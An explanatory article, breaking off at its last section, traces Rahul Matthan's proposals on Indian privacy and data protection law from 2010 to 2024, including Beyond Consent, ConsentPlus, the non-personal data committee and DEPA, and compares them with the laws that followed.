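# Rahul Matthan's role at the Takshashila Institution and in Indian technology policy

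## Matthan, Takshashila and the first privacy proposal, up to 2016

Rahul Matthan is an Indian technology lawyer who has worked on the country's data protection policy since 2010. He co-founded the law firm Trilegal in 2000, according to CBR-IISc's *Rahul Matthan*, a conference biography, and now leads its technology practice. Since 2016 he has also written "Ex Machina", a weekly column in the business newspaper Mint. Carnegie Endowment's *Rahul Matthan* lists the column and two recent books, *Privacy 3.0* and *The Third Way*, the latter about India's approach to data governance. His legal practice overlaps with his policy work because a data protection law would bind the kinds of companies Trilegal advises. According to Takshashila Institution's *Rahul Matthan*, he advises Indian and foreign companies on matters including privacy and encryption rules.

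The Takshashila Institution, which gave Matthan a fellowship, is an independent public policy think tank and school in Bengaluru. A circle of bloggers on foreign affairs and public policy founded it in mid-2009 (Takshashila Institution, *Milestones*). Its first regular course, a 12-week online certificate in public policy, opened with 25 students. Its staff and fellows also write research papers and hold roundtables, and these often draw on each other. *Charting a New Framework for Data Protection in India* (Matthan and Venkataraman, 2017), for example, reports on a September 2017 roundtable where participants discussed an earlier Takshashila paper. The institution's code of conduct requires everyone associated with it to keep their personal opinions separate from the institution's (Takshashila Institution, *Welcome to Takshashila*). That separation takes some care with Matthan, who has also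 worked for the government and for Trilegal.

### Consultations and committees

Public consultation is one of the two main ways Indian ministries and regulators take in outside views. The ministry or regulator publishes a paper on a problem and invites written comments from anyone. Matthan (2017) is one such comment, which Takshashila sent to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI).

The other way is the expert committee, for which the government chooses the members and sets the task. The Planning Commission's memorandum *Constitution of Group of experts to deliberate on Privacy issues* (December 2011) names a retired chief justice as chairman and eleven other members, including officials, the heads of two industry bodies, a television journalist and a researcher. It gives them three tasks and about three months. The group was to make suggestions "for consideration" by the department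 drafting the bill, but the department could ignore them, as a ministry can ignore replies to a consultation.

A similarity between someone's proposal and a later law is weak evidence of influence, because many people contribute to an official text and two drafters may have copied the same foreign statute. A citation is stronger evidence, since it shows that officials knew of the work. Membership of the committee that wrote the text is stronger still, though a member may have lost the argument on any given clause. Only authorship ties a person to the wording, and even then officials may have edited it.

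### The record of the fellowship

Takshashila's pages about Matthan give no start or end date for the fellowship, so its dates have to be estimated from other documents. A footnote in the TRAI submission of November 2017 lists Matthan as a partner at Trilegal and a Fellow at Takshashila. A 2021 article on health records in BMJ Global Health, by Saksena, Matthan and colleagues, gives Takshashila as Matthan's affiliation.

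After that, the institution's own pages differ on whether Matthan is still a fellow. On its older website, Badri (2021), in *Rahul Matthan*, wrote that Matthan "was a Fellow" with the Technology & Policy Research Programme. The entry is dated 27 September 2021, but someone may have changed the tense later, so the date does not show when the fellowship ended. The Takshashila school's page still reads "is a Fellow", but it is clearly old. It lists Matthan on Trilegal's management committee, whereas Future of Privacy Forum's *Rahul Matthan*, a current biography, describes that service as past and Matthan as a member of the firm's board.

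The Takshashila Institution's staff list, *Team Takshashila*, is also inconclusive. It did not include Matthan in July 2025. By June 2026 it listed him under "Visiting Faculty", but his caption still read "Fellow with Takshashila's Technology & Policy Research Programme", the wording of the old biography. The most likely reading is that Matthan was a fellow in 2017, kept the affiliation into 2021, and has since had a looser, teaching connection. None of these documents connects Takshashila with his work for the government in 2010.

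### Consent, controllers and subjects

Suppose someone orders medicine through a pharmacy's app and taps "I agree" before the first purchase. The customer is the *data subject*, the person the data is about. The pharmacy company is the *data controller*, because it decides why and how to use the names, addresses and prescriptions it collects. (Indian drafts from 2018 on call the two the "data principal" and the "data fiduciary".) Under the *consent model* of data protection, the customer's tap makes the collection and use lawful. If the terms allowed the company to pass purchase histories to an insurer, and the insurer then raised the customer's premium, the customer would have little ground for legal complaint, having agreed to the terms. Matthan later attacked this weakness in the Takshashila Institution's *Beyond Consent* (2017), but in 2010 he still built a proposed law around consent.

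Aadhaar is the identity number that the Indian government issues to residents, whose fingerprints and eye scans it records. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is the country's instant payment system, which the customer would probably use to pay for the medicine. Article 14's *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World* names both as parts of India's digital public infrastructure. In 2010, UPI did not yet exist, and Aadhaar was just starting as the Unique Identification (UID) project. The government wanted a privacy law because of that project.

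### The 2010 approach paper

Matthan seems to have come to the work through a personal recommendation. By his own account, relayed in Business Today's *Without Bias* (2019), the effort for a privacy law was started by Nandan Nilekani, then chairman of the authority that runs Aadhaar. According to a 2018 review in Business Standard, Nilekani recommended Matthan to the prime minister, Manmohan Singh.

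The official record starts in May 2010, when a committee of the government's most senior civil servants discussed data privacy and decided to set up a group of officers. The government formed the group on 11 June, according to the Lok Sabha's *Protection of Personal Data* (2011), a minister's written answer to the lower house of Parliament. Later that month the group asked the public for suggestions, as Sachdeva (2010) reported in *DoPT invites suggestions for protection of data and privacy of individuals*. Few suggestions came from civil society, and mostly officials attended the workshop that followed. Accountability Initiative's *Coming soon* (2010) reported "barely two or three" civil society representatives there. The Department of Personnel and Training published an approach paper for comment on 18 October, according to Ananthapur.

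According to its opening note, the paper was prepared by "Shri Rahul Matthan of Tri Legal Services", an active participant in the group's discussions. The department circulated it "with some modifications", including suggestions from Kamlesh Bajaj, head of the Data Security Council of India, an industry body. Matthan was therefore the author, though nobody outside the department can tell which sentences the officials changed. He was a lawyer at Trilegal and not a member of the group, which was made up of civil servants. The text was a list of recommendations for a bill, with no clauses or penalties, so Agarwal (2010) overstated it in the Mint article *Legal action on personal data misuse* by describing it as the first draft of the legislation. "The penalties will be decided when the final legislation is scripted," Matthan told the newspaper.

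In *Approach Paper for a Legislation on Privacy*, Matthan argued that India needed a privacy law because the government was changing how it kept its records. He called India "not a particularly private nation" and wrote that its citizens had come to little harm from this because each agency held its data in its own format and could not easily combine it with another's. The UID number would end this accidental protection. Once many agencies, and later private firms, filed people under the same number, anyone with access could join the files. Existing law offered little help. Courts had derived a right to privacy from the Constitution, but had done so in cases against the state, and the data provisions of the Information Technology Act did not cover paper records. One of those provisions punished disclosure in breach of contract but gave the victim no compensation.

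Matthan also considered letting industry regulate itself, with independent agencies certifying companies that volunteered. He objected that people would still have no legal remedy if a certified company lost their data. He concluded that a statute was necessary, though industry associations might fill in the detail.

The statute was to be a "framework": a short law of principles, with a regulator approving more detailed guidelines for each sector. It would bind government and private bodies equally, as 92 per cent of the foreign laws in Matthan's survey did. The principles numbered ten:

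- notice
- choice and consent
- limits on collection
- limits on use
- access and correction
- security
- consent before disclosure to third parties
- openness
- accountability of the data controller
- prevention of harm

Matthan's proposal relied mainly on consent. It called for informed written consent before data was collected, with narrow exceptions, and a right to withdraw that consent later. Matthan recognised that people who cannot read would have difficulty giving written consent, and asked the government to address the problem but did not propose how. Sensitive data, which in India should include caste and biometrics, would get stronger protection. Controllers would be responsible for the faults of the firms they hired to process data, and would have to delete data once it had served its purpose. Matthan wanted the law to prevent the linking of databases or, failing that, to impose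 safeguards on it.

The paper set out three options for enforcement: a separate regulator with strong powers, an ombudsman who relied on self-regulation, or an extension of the existing information commissions, which hear appeals under the Right to Information Act. Bajaj's organisation favoured the ombudsman. Matthan recommended a regulator able to set "standards both technological and operational", and suggested housing it with the information commissioners.

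### The criticisms

The most detailed reply came in November 2010 from the Centre for Internet and Society, a Bengaluru research and advocacy group. Its staff praised the drafters' use of international practice and agreed that the law should cover both public and private bodies. They objected mainly to the proposal's scope, writing that Matthan had used privacy, data protection and security interchangeably and that the result was data protection "masquerading as a privacy legislation". They argued that a privacy law should also cover the body, the home and personal decisions.

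The Centre also caught an error in the approach paper, which said that every Indian privacy case concerned government action. The Centre pointed to consumer cases about hospitals, banks and telephone companies. A later government report supports the Centre at least on hospitals, as it describes a Supreme Court judgment on a hospital that had disclosed a blood donor's HIV status.

The Centre rejected any role for industry bodies in guarding privacy, because those for mutual funds and microfinance had given it "little cause for optimism" about self-regulation. It also doubted that a framework law with guidelines for each sector would add much, since the telecom, banking and securities regulators already issued privacy rules. Matthan had suggested that a country of over a billion people with no experience of data protection could not manage a law as strict as Europe's. The Centre thought the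 large population made a strict law more necessary, since more people stood to lose.

The sharpest disagreement was about open government. Matthan had warned that officials who published the names and details of welfare recipients, to prove that the money had reached them, were exposing personal data, and that UID numbers would make the lists easy to combine. The Centre replied that activists had fought for those lists and used them against corrupt officials, but it accepted that the lists could include fewer personal details. Three years later, Agarwal and Jha reported in *Saving privacy as we knew it* that the national rural employment scheme was publishing its beneficiaries' full bank account numbers, which bore out part of Matthan's worry. But the Centre had the stronger argument about the regulator. Public bodies often cited privacy when they refused to release information, and an official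 whose job was to favour disclosure would be badly placed to protect privacy too.

### From approach paper to stalled bill

Within months, the project had grown into a right to privacy bill, much broader than the one Matthan had outlined. By January 2011 a draft data protection bill was before the group of officers, who decided that the law should also cover telephone tapping and surveillance, according to the timeline in Singh's *Big Brothers will keep watching you* (2016). The Centre had asked for a wider law two months earlier. A scandal over leaked recordings of a corporate lobbyist's calls, which the tax department had tapped, had also raised public demand for one. Singh does not link the officers' decision to either the request or the scandal.

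In December 2011 the Planning Commission, the government's economic planning body, appointed the expert group described above, led by A. P. Shah, a former chief justice of the Delhi High Court. The group's members included Bajaj and a manager from the Centre for Internet and Society. The memorandum does not list Matthan. The group met seven times (Hickok 2012, *Q&A to the Report of the Group of Experts on Privacy*) and delivered its report on 16 October 2012, more than six months late.

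Shah's group proposed nine privacy principles in the Planning Commission's *Report of the Group of Experts on Privacy*. All nine have counterparts among the approach paper's ten, which also include prevention of harm. Both lists came from surveys of foreign rules, so the overlap does not show that the group borrowed from the approach paper. The group set out its own comparison of European, Canadian, Australian and other models in a table. It departed from the approach paper by seeking protection from interception, video surveillance and the misuse of DNA, and by recommending privacy commissioners who would share enforcement with self-regulating industry organisations. That arrangement was closer to the one Bajaj's council had urged in 2010 than to Matthan's regulator.

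The Lok Sabha's *Panel on Privacy of Individuals* (2012) records that the government sent the report to the Department of Personnel and Training (DoPT) for use in the bill. The intelligence agencies then opposed the bill. In August 2013 the national security adviser called a meeting to present their concerns, and the draft of January 2014 gave them wider exemptions, though not the blanket exemption they wanted. In December 2015 the department advised the ministry responsible for information technology to amend the Information Technology Act to cover data privacy, partly because Indian outsourcing firms were losing European contracts over the lack of a data law. By July 2016 the broader privacy bill had stalled. An official told Singh, "The DoPT will not drop it, but it will not do anything about it."

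Data protection, the subject of Matthan's paper, thus survived as a legislative project after the broader privacy bill stalled. The agencies' resistance is enough to explain this without assuming that the paper had any influence. The Reporters' Collective's *Union gov't shredded Right to Privacy Bill at the behest of intelligence* recounts that in March 2018 the government admitted to a parliamentary committee that the agencies had wanted a blanket exemption and that the privacy bill had made no progress. The government pointed the committee instead to a separate data protection law, which Parliament passed in August 2023.

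## The Takshashila proposals on data protection, 2017 to 2018

In July 2017 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set up a committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, to draft a data protection bill. Matthan was not a member, but on 19 July he published his own proposal, *Beyond Consent*, as a Takshashila fellow. The paper carried a notice that it did not necessarily represent the institution's recommendations. In it he argued that the law should stop relying on consent, although in 2010 he had wanted informed written consent before anyone collected data.

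### Why consent fails

One of Matthan's three reasons was consent fatigue. When companies collected little data and rarely shared it, people could understand what they were agreeing to. People now face so many long, standard-form contracts that they agree without reading them. Matthan cited a 2008 estimate that the time Americans would need to read every privacy policy thoroughly was worth more than $781 billion.

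Another problem with relying on consent was the linking of databases. In a 2017 interview with the Indian business publication Founding Fuel (*Consent isn't enough to protect data. We need accountability*), Matthan gave the example of a company combining someone's fitness-tracker data with records of their food, purchases or location. The person may have agreed to each collection separately, but could hardly have judged what the combined data would reveal.

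The last reason was that algorithms can turn harmless data into personal data. Indian law did not require consent for collecting non-personal data, yet a machine-learning system can find patterns in that data and build an accurate profile of someone. A company could then learn something intimate about a person without having to ask for consent.

Consent fatigue is the weakest of these reasons, because shorter and clearer notices might reduce it. Better notices do not help with the other two, because a notice cannot describe an inference that the company has not yet made.

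### The rights model

Under Matthan's *rights model*, the law would not restrict the collection of data or require consent beforehand. Everyone would instead hold four rights against any controller that handled their data:

- **Fair treatment:** decisions based on data must be free of bias.
- **Information:** people can find out what a controller holds about them, how it has used the data and who has seen it, and can have errors corrected.
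- **Security:** controllers must store, process and transfer data safely.
- **A right against processing:** people can tell a controller to stop using their data, perhaps through a dashboard that shows which services they would lose.

Companies could still ask for consent, as many must do under foreign laws, but consent would not protect them if they caused harm. Matthan listed four kinds of harm. Financial harm covers direct losses and anything else a court can put a price on. Reputational harm is damage to a person's name or social standing, which can make it hard to find a job. Manipulation of choice occurs when a controller uses past data to narrow what a person can see or buy. Discrimination is unfair treatment involving products or services the person is entitled to.

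A controller that caused harm would first have to restore the person to their earlier position and, if it could not, pay compensation. Where several controllers had handled the data and nobody could divide the blame, each would be liable for the full amount. Matthan told Founding Fuel that the victim could then pursue the richest of them, and that this would make every company careful about what data it passed on. A security failure would bring a fine or imprisonment even if nobody was harmed.

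Matthan wanted penalties similar to those in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. He gave the GDPR's maximum fine as 5 per cent of a company's global turnover, but it is 4 per cent or €20 million, whichever is higher. Under his proposal, a Data Commissioner would set standards, investigate complaints and award damages of up to 5 per cent of global turnover.

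The model also applied to the state. Since nobody would need consent, police and security agencies would not need an exemption from it, but they would be accountable for harm. Before a broad investigation that affected many people's privacy, an agency would need approval from a special court modelled on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Someone who stops a private company from using their data loses that company's service, but Matthan found it unclear what should happen when someone stops the state from using data it needs to confirm their identity.

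### A biased loan, audited in three stages

Matthan's main example was a bank whose algorithm learns from past data to refuse loans to people from "backward castes", groups that have historically faced discrimination. An applicant with good credit is refused without knowing why. To catch such cases, Matthan proposed the *learned intermediary*, a certified auditor with the technical training to detect bias in algorithms. The audit would have up to three stages. The numbers below are invented.

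The bank publishes the queries it runs on its database of applicants. If it ran a query about caste, the auditor would see at once that something was wrong, because caste is irrelevant to a loan. But if the bank asks only about income, repayment history and home locality, the auditor finds nothing to object to.

In a black-box audit, the auditor compares the algorithm's inputs with its outputs, without looking inside it. The bank approves 480 of 1,000 applicants from backward castes and 800 of 1,000 other applicants with the same incomes and repayment histories. Neither income nor repayment history can explain the gap of 32 percentage points.

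**Access to the algorithm.** Because of that result, the bank must open the algorithm to the auditor, who finds that it deducts points for certain localities. Most people in those localities belong to backward castes, and the bank rarely lent to them in the past. Once the bank removes locality from the calculation, approvals in the first group rise from 480 to 770. The old version had turned away at least 290 people whom the corrected one would accept. The bank would have to notify those affected and either reconsider their applications or compensate them.

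The black-box audit works only if the auditor knows the applicants' castes, and a bank that never asks about caste may not have that information. Matthan did not address this difficulty. He suggested adding random "noise" to the processing as one remedy, but its effect would depend on where it was added. Scrambling the locality field would work much like deleting it, while noise added to the final scores would leave most of the gap in place.

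### From the rights model to ConsentPlus

On 4 September 2017, Matthan chaired a roundtable on the proposal with twelve participants from research groups, technology firms and the investment firm Omidyar Network, among others. Manasa Venkataraman and Ajay Patri, researchers at Takshashila, wrote up the participants' views in *Charting a New Framework for Data Protection in India*, without attributing them to individuals. One objection was that a law overriding people's consent would be paternalistic, since people should be free to trust a company despite the risk. Participants also discussed a "consent+ model", in which accountability would apply only where one could reasonably infer that the person had not agreed to harm, and consent would govern everything else.

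Participants also said that India's existing security audits added cost and complexity but did little for security, and that new ones might burden start-ups. They worried that publishing database queries might reveal trade secrets. One suggestion was that government departments that broke the law should pay a penalty set as a percentage of their budget.

The proposal changed that autumn, when the telecom regulator, TRAI, consulted on data privacy. Matthan, Venkataraman and Patri (2017) told TRAI in *Privacy, Security and Ownership of Data in the Telecom Sector* that it could set standards for telephone and internet providers but not for the whole digital economy. They wrote that several of TRAI's questions belonged with MeitY. They recommended the rights model but added a defence under which a controller would not be liable if it proved that it had processed the data with due diligence. In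 August Matthan had told Founding Fuel that a company should answer for a gender-biased algorithm even if it had intended no bias. Under the new defence, a careful company could avoid liability, and the victim would be left without compensation.

A larger change followed in February 2018, in Takshashila's reply to a White Paper from the Srikrishna committee. Matthan, Venkataraman and Patri (2018), in *A Data Protection Framework for India*, called their new model "ConsentPlus". A company would need consent for data that people gave when they signed up for a service. It would not need consent for data it gathered later, as people used the service or passed a sensor, but it would be accountable for harm. The roundtable participants' criticism probably influenced the revision, because the name resembles the roundtable's "consent+" and the roundtable had also suggested accountability for cases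 where nobody could obtain consent in advance.

The reply also softened the model's enforcement. In July Matthan had wanted every controller in a chain to be liable for the whole harm, but the reply limited liability to those at fault. It lowered the ceiling for penalties to 4 per cent of average turnover within India or a fixed sum, whichever was higher. Matthan and colleagues opposed criminal penalties for companies and called a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches unrealistic, although *Beyond Consent* had set a deadline of 24 hours. They said audits need not be mandatory, but also proposed penalties for companies that failed to carry out "statutory" audits.

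Most of these changes made the law easier on companies. The reasons given were that India had no experience with such a law, that data often passes through many hands, and that global firms might face penalties in several countries at once. Strict liability (liability without fault) could come later, once courts had built up precedents. The proposals on surveillance changed less, and the reply still recommended prior judicial approval for mass surveillance and a body with judicial members to approve exemptions for national security. Matthan also argued for accountability in *Privacy 3.0* (2018), a book for general readers that traces the history of privacy law.

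### Proof, auditors and autonomy

The rights model depends on people being able to prove harm, which is often difficult. A rejected borrower, for example, does not know about the algorithm behind the decision. Matthan accepted this and proposed learned intermediaries, who would look for bias that no individual could see. But he conceded in *Beyond Consent* that a bias might stay hidden for years and affect many people before an auditor found it. Some invasions of privacy may not even count as harm. Participants at the 2017 roundtable asked about a company that works out who someone is from scattered data but has not yet used the knowledge. That person has not lost money, reputation or choices, and the model does not make clear whether the company would be liable.

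The auditors would need supervision themselves. In July 2017 Matthan admitted that no standard defined bias, so learned intermediaries would have to use their own judgment, which the Data Commissioner would check from time to time. He compared them to chartered accountants and hoped they would publish privacy ratings, as credit rating agencies do for debt. But companies usually pay their own accountants and rating agencies, which gives both a reason to be lenient. In the February 2018 reply, Matthan and colleagues weakened the supervision further by advising against having the data protection authority register or monitor auditors. They preferred certification by an independent association.

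The objection about autonomy is the most serious, because the rights model lets companies collect data without asking. Matthan answered it in an online discussion on 1 September 2017, a week after the Supreme Court ruled that privacy is a fundamental right. He acknowledged in Founding Fuel's *The future of privacy* that the judges seemed to favour the European model, which he regarded as based on consent. But he thought people would have as much autonomy if they could stop a company from using data it had already collected about them. He was willing to make an exception for children and keep consent. In the August interview, he had suggested that people could switch uses of their data on and off with the consent tools of IndiaStack, a set of shared digital systems. These tools were a forerunner of DEPA.

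That answer works only if people know who has their data, which Matthan himself called "the challenge". The right to information in *Beyond Consent* would have helped. ConsentPlus, the later version, was weaker on this point because it removed the rights to notice, access and correction for data that companies gathered without consent. It kept the option to opt out, but people would have had little way of learning what to opt out of.

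### What reached the law

The earliest official text to resemble the rights model came from the Reserve Bank of India. Its Household Finance Committee published a report on 24 August 2017, the day of the Supreme Court's privacy judgment. Raveendran (2017) reported in *Coincidence of convergence* that the committee suggested "the adoption of a rights-based privacy framework", in contrast with the usual consent-based one, though the committee said privacy was not its main concern. The report has an appendix entitled "Rights-based data protection framework". Matthan was not a member of the committee, but the Reserve Bank lists him, as a Trilegal lawyer, on its legal advisory subcommittee and one other. The timing and wording suggest that he contributed to the idea, but the membership lists do not show who wrote the appendix.

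Srikrishna's Committee of Experts cited *Beyond Consent* twice in its White Paper of November 2017. One citation supports the point that consent worked when companies had few uses for data. The other describes "a much more aggressive use of accountability", in which controllers are responsible for any harm that results from a breach or from their processing. The next pages of the White Paper discuss financial loss, damaged reputation, restricted choice, joint liability and audits for hidden bias, all of which appear in *Beyond Consent*, but the committee did not cite it for them.

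The committee took up only part of the proposal. It provisionally held that consent should be one of the grounds for using data, and added that controllers could be liable for certain well-defined harms without proof that they had broken any other rule. The drafters had therefore seriously considered Matthan's central idea. He had told Founding Fuel in August that he did not invent the accountability model, which people had long been discussing.

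His term for the auditors, "learned intermediaries", also entered public debate. In the newspaper column *Data Protection*, Abraham (2018) compared them with three other kinds of go-between: account aggregators, which pass on people's consent; data trusts, which would hold data on people's behalf; and Abraham's own "consent brokers", who would compete to manage people's permissions.

The committee released its draft bill on 27 July 2018, and Matthan chaired a second roundtable two weeks later. The Takshashila Institution's *Justice Srikrishna Committee Documents on Data Protection* records the participants' views, not his. They liked the new terms "data principal" and "data fiduciary", which put the individual at the centre of the law. They thought penalties based on worldwide turnover might be excessive for companies and were unclear for government bodies. They also wanted the state's use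 of data to be proportionate as well as necessary. One suggestion, close to the rights model, was to replace the bill's open-ended list of harms with a general "right against harm". Some participants welcomed leaving surveillance to a separate statute, while others feared this would give the state too much discretion.

The government replaced the bill twice before Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. MeitY issued the detailed rules under the Act in November 2025. The table compares these texts on the main parts of Matthan's proposal. (A crore is ten million, and ₹250 crore was about $30 million in 2023.)

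| | White Paper, 2017 | Draft bill, 2018 | Act of 2023 and Rules of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | One of several grounds | Main ground, with exceptions including state functions | Required, except for listed "legitimate uses" |
| **Data auditors** | Suggests internal and external audits | Registered auditors; yearly audits for significant data fiduciaries | Independent auditors for significant data fiduciaries; the Rules make audits yearly |
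| **Compensation for harm** | Considers liability for defined harms | Yes, if the harm results from a breach of the law | None |
| **Penalties** | Asks whether to use worldwide turnover | Up to ₹15 crore or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to ₹250 crore, regardless of turnover |
| **State exemptions** | Asks about prior judicial approval | Security exemption needs a separate law and must be proportionate | Government may exempt agencies from the whole Act |

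The 2018 bill had compulsory audits and penalties based on worldwide turnover, which made it closer to *Beyond Consent* than to Takshashila's milder submission of that February. Much of this resemblance can be explained without borrowing from Matthan's paper. Burman (2023), in *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law*, identifies the GDPR as the committee's main model, and the GDPR already tied penalties to turnover. Indian rules on sensitive data already called for approved auditors, as the White Paper noted. The bill's term "data fiduciary" is also weak evidence of borrowing, because the American legal scholar Jack Balkin had proposed treating companies as "information fiduciaries" the year before Matthan wrote of a controller's "fiduciary responsibility".

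The 2023 Act left out the central idea of the rights model, liability for harm whether or not the person had consented. The Act lets the government decide which companies count as significant data fiduciaries and so need auditors. It has no equivalent of the special court Matthan proposed. Burman criticises the power to exempt state agencies from the Act completely, because it already frees them from notice and consent when they investigate offences.

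The rejected borrower in Matthan's example would get little from the new law. Under the 2025 Rules, a bank that the government had classed as significant would have to check that its algorithms were unlikely to endanger people's rights under the Act. Those rights include access, correction and erasure, but not fair treatment. If the bank broke the law, the Data Protection Board could impose a penalty, which would go to the government, not the borrower.

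## From data protection to digital public infrastructure, 2019 to 2024

In September 2019, while a data protection bill was still in preparation, MeitY appointed a second committee to consider data that does not identify anyone. Such *non-personal data* includes weather readings, traffic counts, and personal records stripped of names and other identifiers. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, chaired the committee.

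Matthan worked on the committee's report but was not one of the eight committee members, who decided what to recommend. MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (revised draft, December 2020) lists him as a Trilegal partner under "Report Preparation", alongside two people from the research organisation itihaasa, so he helped write the text for Trilegal, not Takshashila. He is also not in the list of members in *Member Consultation*, which the Data Security Council of India circulated about the first draft in July 2020.

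### Community rights over data

The July draft would have forced companies to share data even with other businesses. Under the terms summarised in PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, anyone could ask a company for data for national security, for a public purpose or to help smaller firms compete. The company would receive nothing for raw data and a fair price for data it had substantially processed, and it would not have to share its algorithms. If it refused a request, a new Non-Personal Data Authority would decide whether it had to share the data.

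After receiving more than 1,500 responses, the committee dropped compulsory sharing between businesses for commercial purposes. It kept compulsory sharing for "high-value datasets", which a government body or a non-profit would run for the public good as a "data trustee". One of the committee's examples was a residents' group in Whitefield, a part of Bengaluru, that wants to assemble data on solid waste there. The group would consult the Authority, request data from whoever held it, and open the dataset to organisations registered in India. Companies could charge for preparing their data but not for collecting it.

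The legal basis for all this was a new kind of right, which the committee gave to communities because data such as traffic counts has no data subject. A community was any group "bound by common interests and purposes", and it could claim protection from harm and a share of the data's value.

The committee also took up a problem Matthan had raised in 2017, that harmless data can become personal. It accepted that combining anonymous datasets could identify the people in them, and said that data re-identified this way should again fall under the personal data bill. In July it had wanted companies to get people's consent before anonymising their data, but by December it asked only for notice and a chance to opt out. Many researchers shared the worry about re-identification, so these passages do not show which drafters wrote them.

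Burman (2020) criticised the plan, warning of a "licence-permit raj for the data economy", a reference to the permits Indian officials once used to control industry. The committee replied in its revised draft that data businesses would register once, by disclosure, and would not need a licence. Rathi, Nair and colleagues, at the Centre for Internet and Society, raised concerns about the government's own role in data markets.

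The vagueness of "community" was a deeper problem that the revision did not fix. *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India* (Mishra and Agarwal, 2026) points out that a person belongs to several communities at once and may not know which trustee to turn to. A health ministry might supply a dataset and also be the trustee responsible for preventing its misuse. The committee did not say which right would prevail if the most profitable use of a dataset harmed the people it described.

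Takshashila does not appear to have sent the committee a formal reply, but it republished two columns from the Deccan Chronicle. *India needs to be more mindful in regulating non-personal data* observed that the committee was meant to unlock the value of data, whereas rules on personal data aim to give users more power. *Data is not national wealth, must not be regulated in same manner* objected to officials who treated data as a national asset like the railways. This objection is hard to reconcile with the first principle in the report Matthan helped to prepare, which gives India rights over the data of "its people and organisations". Both columns were marked as personal views, and Takshashila itself took no side.

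The report did not lead to a law. The committee had asked Parliament to keep non-personal data out of the personal data bill, but a joint parliamentary committee widened the bill to cover both, as the Centre for Internet and Society recorded. The government withdrew that bill in August 2022, according to Chambers. By then, MeitY had dropped a plan to sell data and published a draft policy for sharing non-personal datasets with researchers and companies (Deccan Herald). The 2023 Act covers only personal data. Mishra and Agarwal nevertheless see the report's general approach in systems the government built without a dedicated statute, including DEPA.

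### The DPI approach

DEPA is one example of what Matthan and others began to promote abroad as digital public infrastructure (DPI). Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023) wrote *What is the DPI Approach?* to give diplomats and engineers a common language for it. Carnegie India published the essay in May 2023. Keyzom Ngodup Massally worked on digital programmes at the United Nations Development Programme, and Rudra Chaudhuri directed Carnegie India. The three wrote in a personal capacity, and Matthan's biography in the essay mentions Trilegal and the Finance Ministry but not Takshashila.

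Governments have usually bought a digital system from a vendor, who builds a closed product and must then be paid for every change. Under the DPI approach, the government instead helps to design a set of shared technical rules, or *protocols*, on which many firms can build. The essay defines the approach by three elements:

- **Common design:** the parts are open, work with one another and can be upgraded separately, and data stays where it is instead of moving to a central store.
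- **Governance:** laws and institutions are combined with legal obligations written into the system's code.
- **Private participation:** companies compete to build the services that people actually use.

India's payment system, UPI, shows how these fit together. A customer of one bank can pay through another bank's app, or through Google Pay, because all of them follow the same protocol. Companies can add to UPI without asking permission. In the Mercatus Center's early 2024 interview, *Rahul Matthan on AI, Privacy, and Digital Public Infrastructure*, Matthan's favourite example is the small speaker that announces each payment in a market trader's own language.

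The second element is what Matthan calls *techno-legal regulation*. The law states a few general principles, and a regulator has engineers build them into the protocol, so that a firm complies just by taking part. When the technology changes, the regulator amends the protocol rather than the law. Matthan argued for this because detailed statutes soon become outdated. European lawmakers, for example, had to rework their draft AI Act when generative AI arrived.

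### A loan application through DEPA

Suppose a tailor with accounts at two banks applies to a third for a loan. In the past she might have brought paper statements or handed over her passwords. With DEPA, the lender sends a request to an *account aggregator*, a go-between licensed by the Reserve Bank. The request might cover twelve months of statements from both banks, for this loan application only, with access ending after a week. She approves these terms on her phone. The aggregator then sends a signed, machine-readable record of her consent to the two banks, which check it and release the encrypted statements. The aggregator passes them to the lender but cannot read them.

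| | Rule set by law | Carried out by software | Not guaranteed by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taking part** | Aggregators need a licence; lenders must be regulated financial firms | Refuses requests from outside the network | That a licensed lender behaves honestly |
| **Consent** | The customer agrees to specific data for a specific purpose | Releases nothing without a valid consent record | That she understood the terms or could afford to refuse |
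| **Transfer** | The aggregator may not store her financial data | Encrypts the statements for the lender alone | That the lender keeps them secure afterwards |
| **Use** | The lender must keep to the stated purpose | Blocks new requests when consent expires | That the lender deletes its copies or uses them for nothing else |

The software controls the movement of the data well but barely controls its later use. Once the lender has opened the statements, it can copy them like any other file, and only an audit or a complaint would reveal a breach. DEPA also does not govern the lending decision. If the lender used the biased algorithm from Matthan's 2017 example, the tailor could lose her loan even if every step of the transfer worked as designed.

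### Consent after 2017

Matthan's support for a system that runs on consent can be partly reconciled with *Beyond Consent*, because he had never wanted to abolish consent, only to stop companies from using it as a defence, and had suggested using DEPA's forerunner in 2017.

DEPA also improves on the "I agree" button because the tailor decides about one set of records, for one purpose, when someone needs them. This should reduce consent fatigue, at least while requests are rare. DEPA does not address Matthan's objections about linked databases and algorithms, and may make those problems worse, since a lender can now assemble a customer's records from several banks in seconds.

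Matthan continued to criticise consent after the government adopted DEPA. In a 2021 article in BMJ Global Health, Saksena, Matthan and colleagues examined India's plan for a national exchange of health records. They argued that consent would not adequately protect patients once their records could be shared almost instantly and combined or re-identified. They proposed supplementing consent with safeguards that included duties on those who use the data and privacy protections in the technology.

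In the 2024 interview with the Mercatus Center, he described a "privacy paradox". Informed consent requires a company to tell people everything relevant, but nobody can absorb that much information, let alone for hundreds of services. "Is it really meaningful to give us this control?" he asked, and he admitted that he had no clear solution.

Matthan's view of informed consent thus changed little between 2017 and 2024, while the law around it changed more. After the 2023 Act, India had the consent tools he had recommended but not the liability for harm he had wanted alongside them. He has a good case that DEPA is better than the old form of consent, but by his own 2017 argument it is not enough.

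### The Third Way

Matthan made the general case for techno-legal regulation in his 2023 book *The Third Way*. He contrasted this approach with the three models of digital regulation that the legal scholar Anu Bradford distinguishes in *Digital Empires*: the market-driven American model, the state-driven Chinese model and the rights-driven European model.

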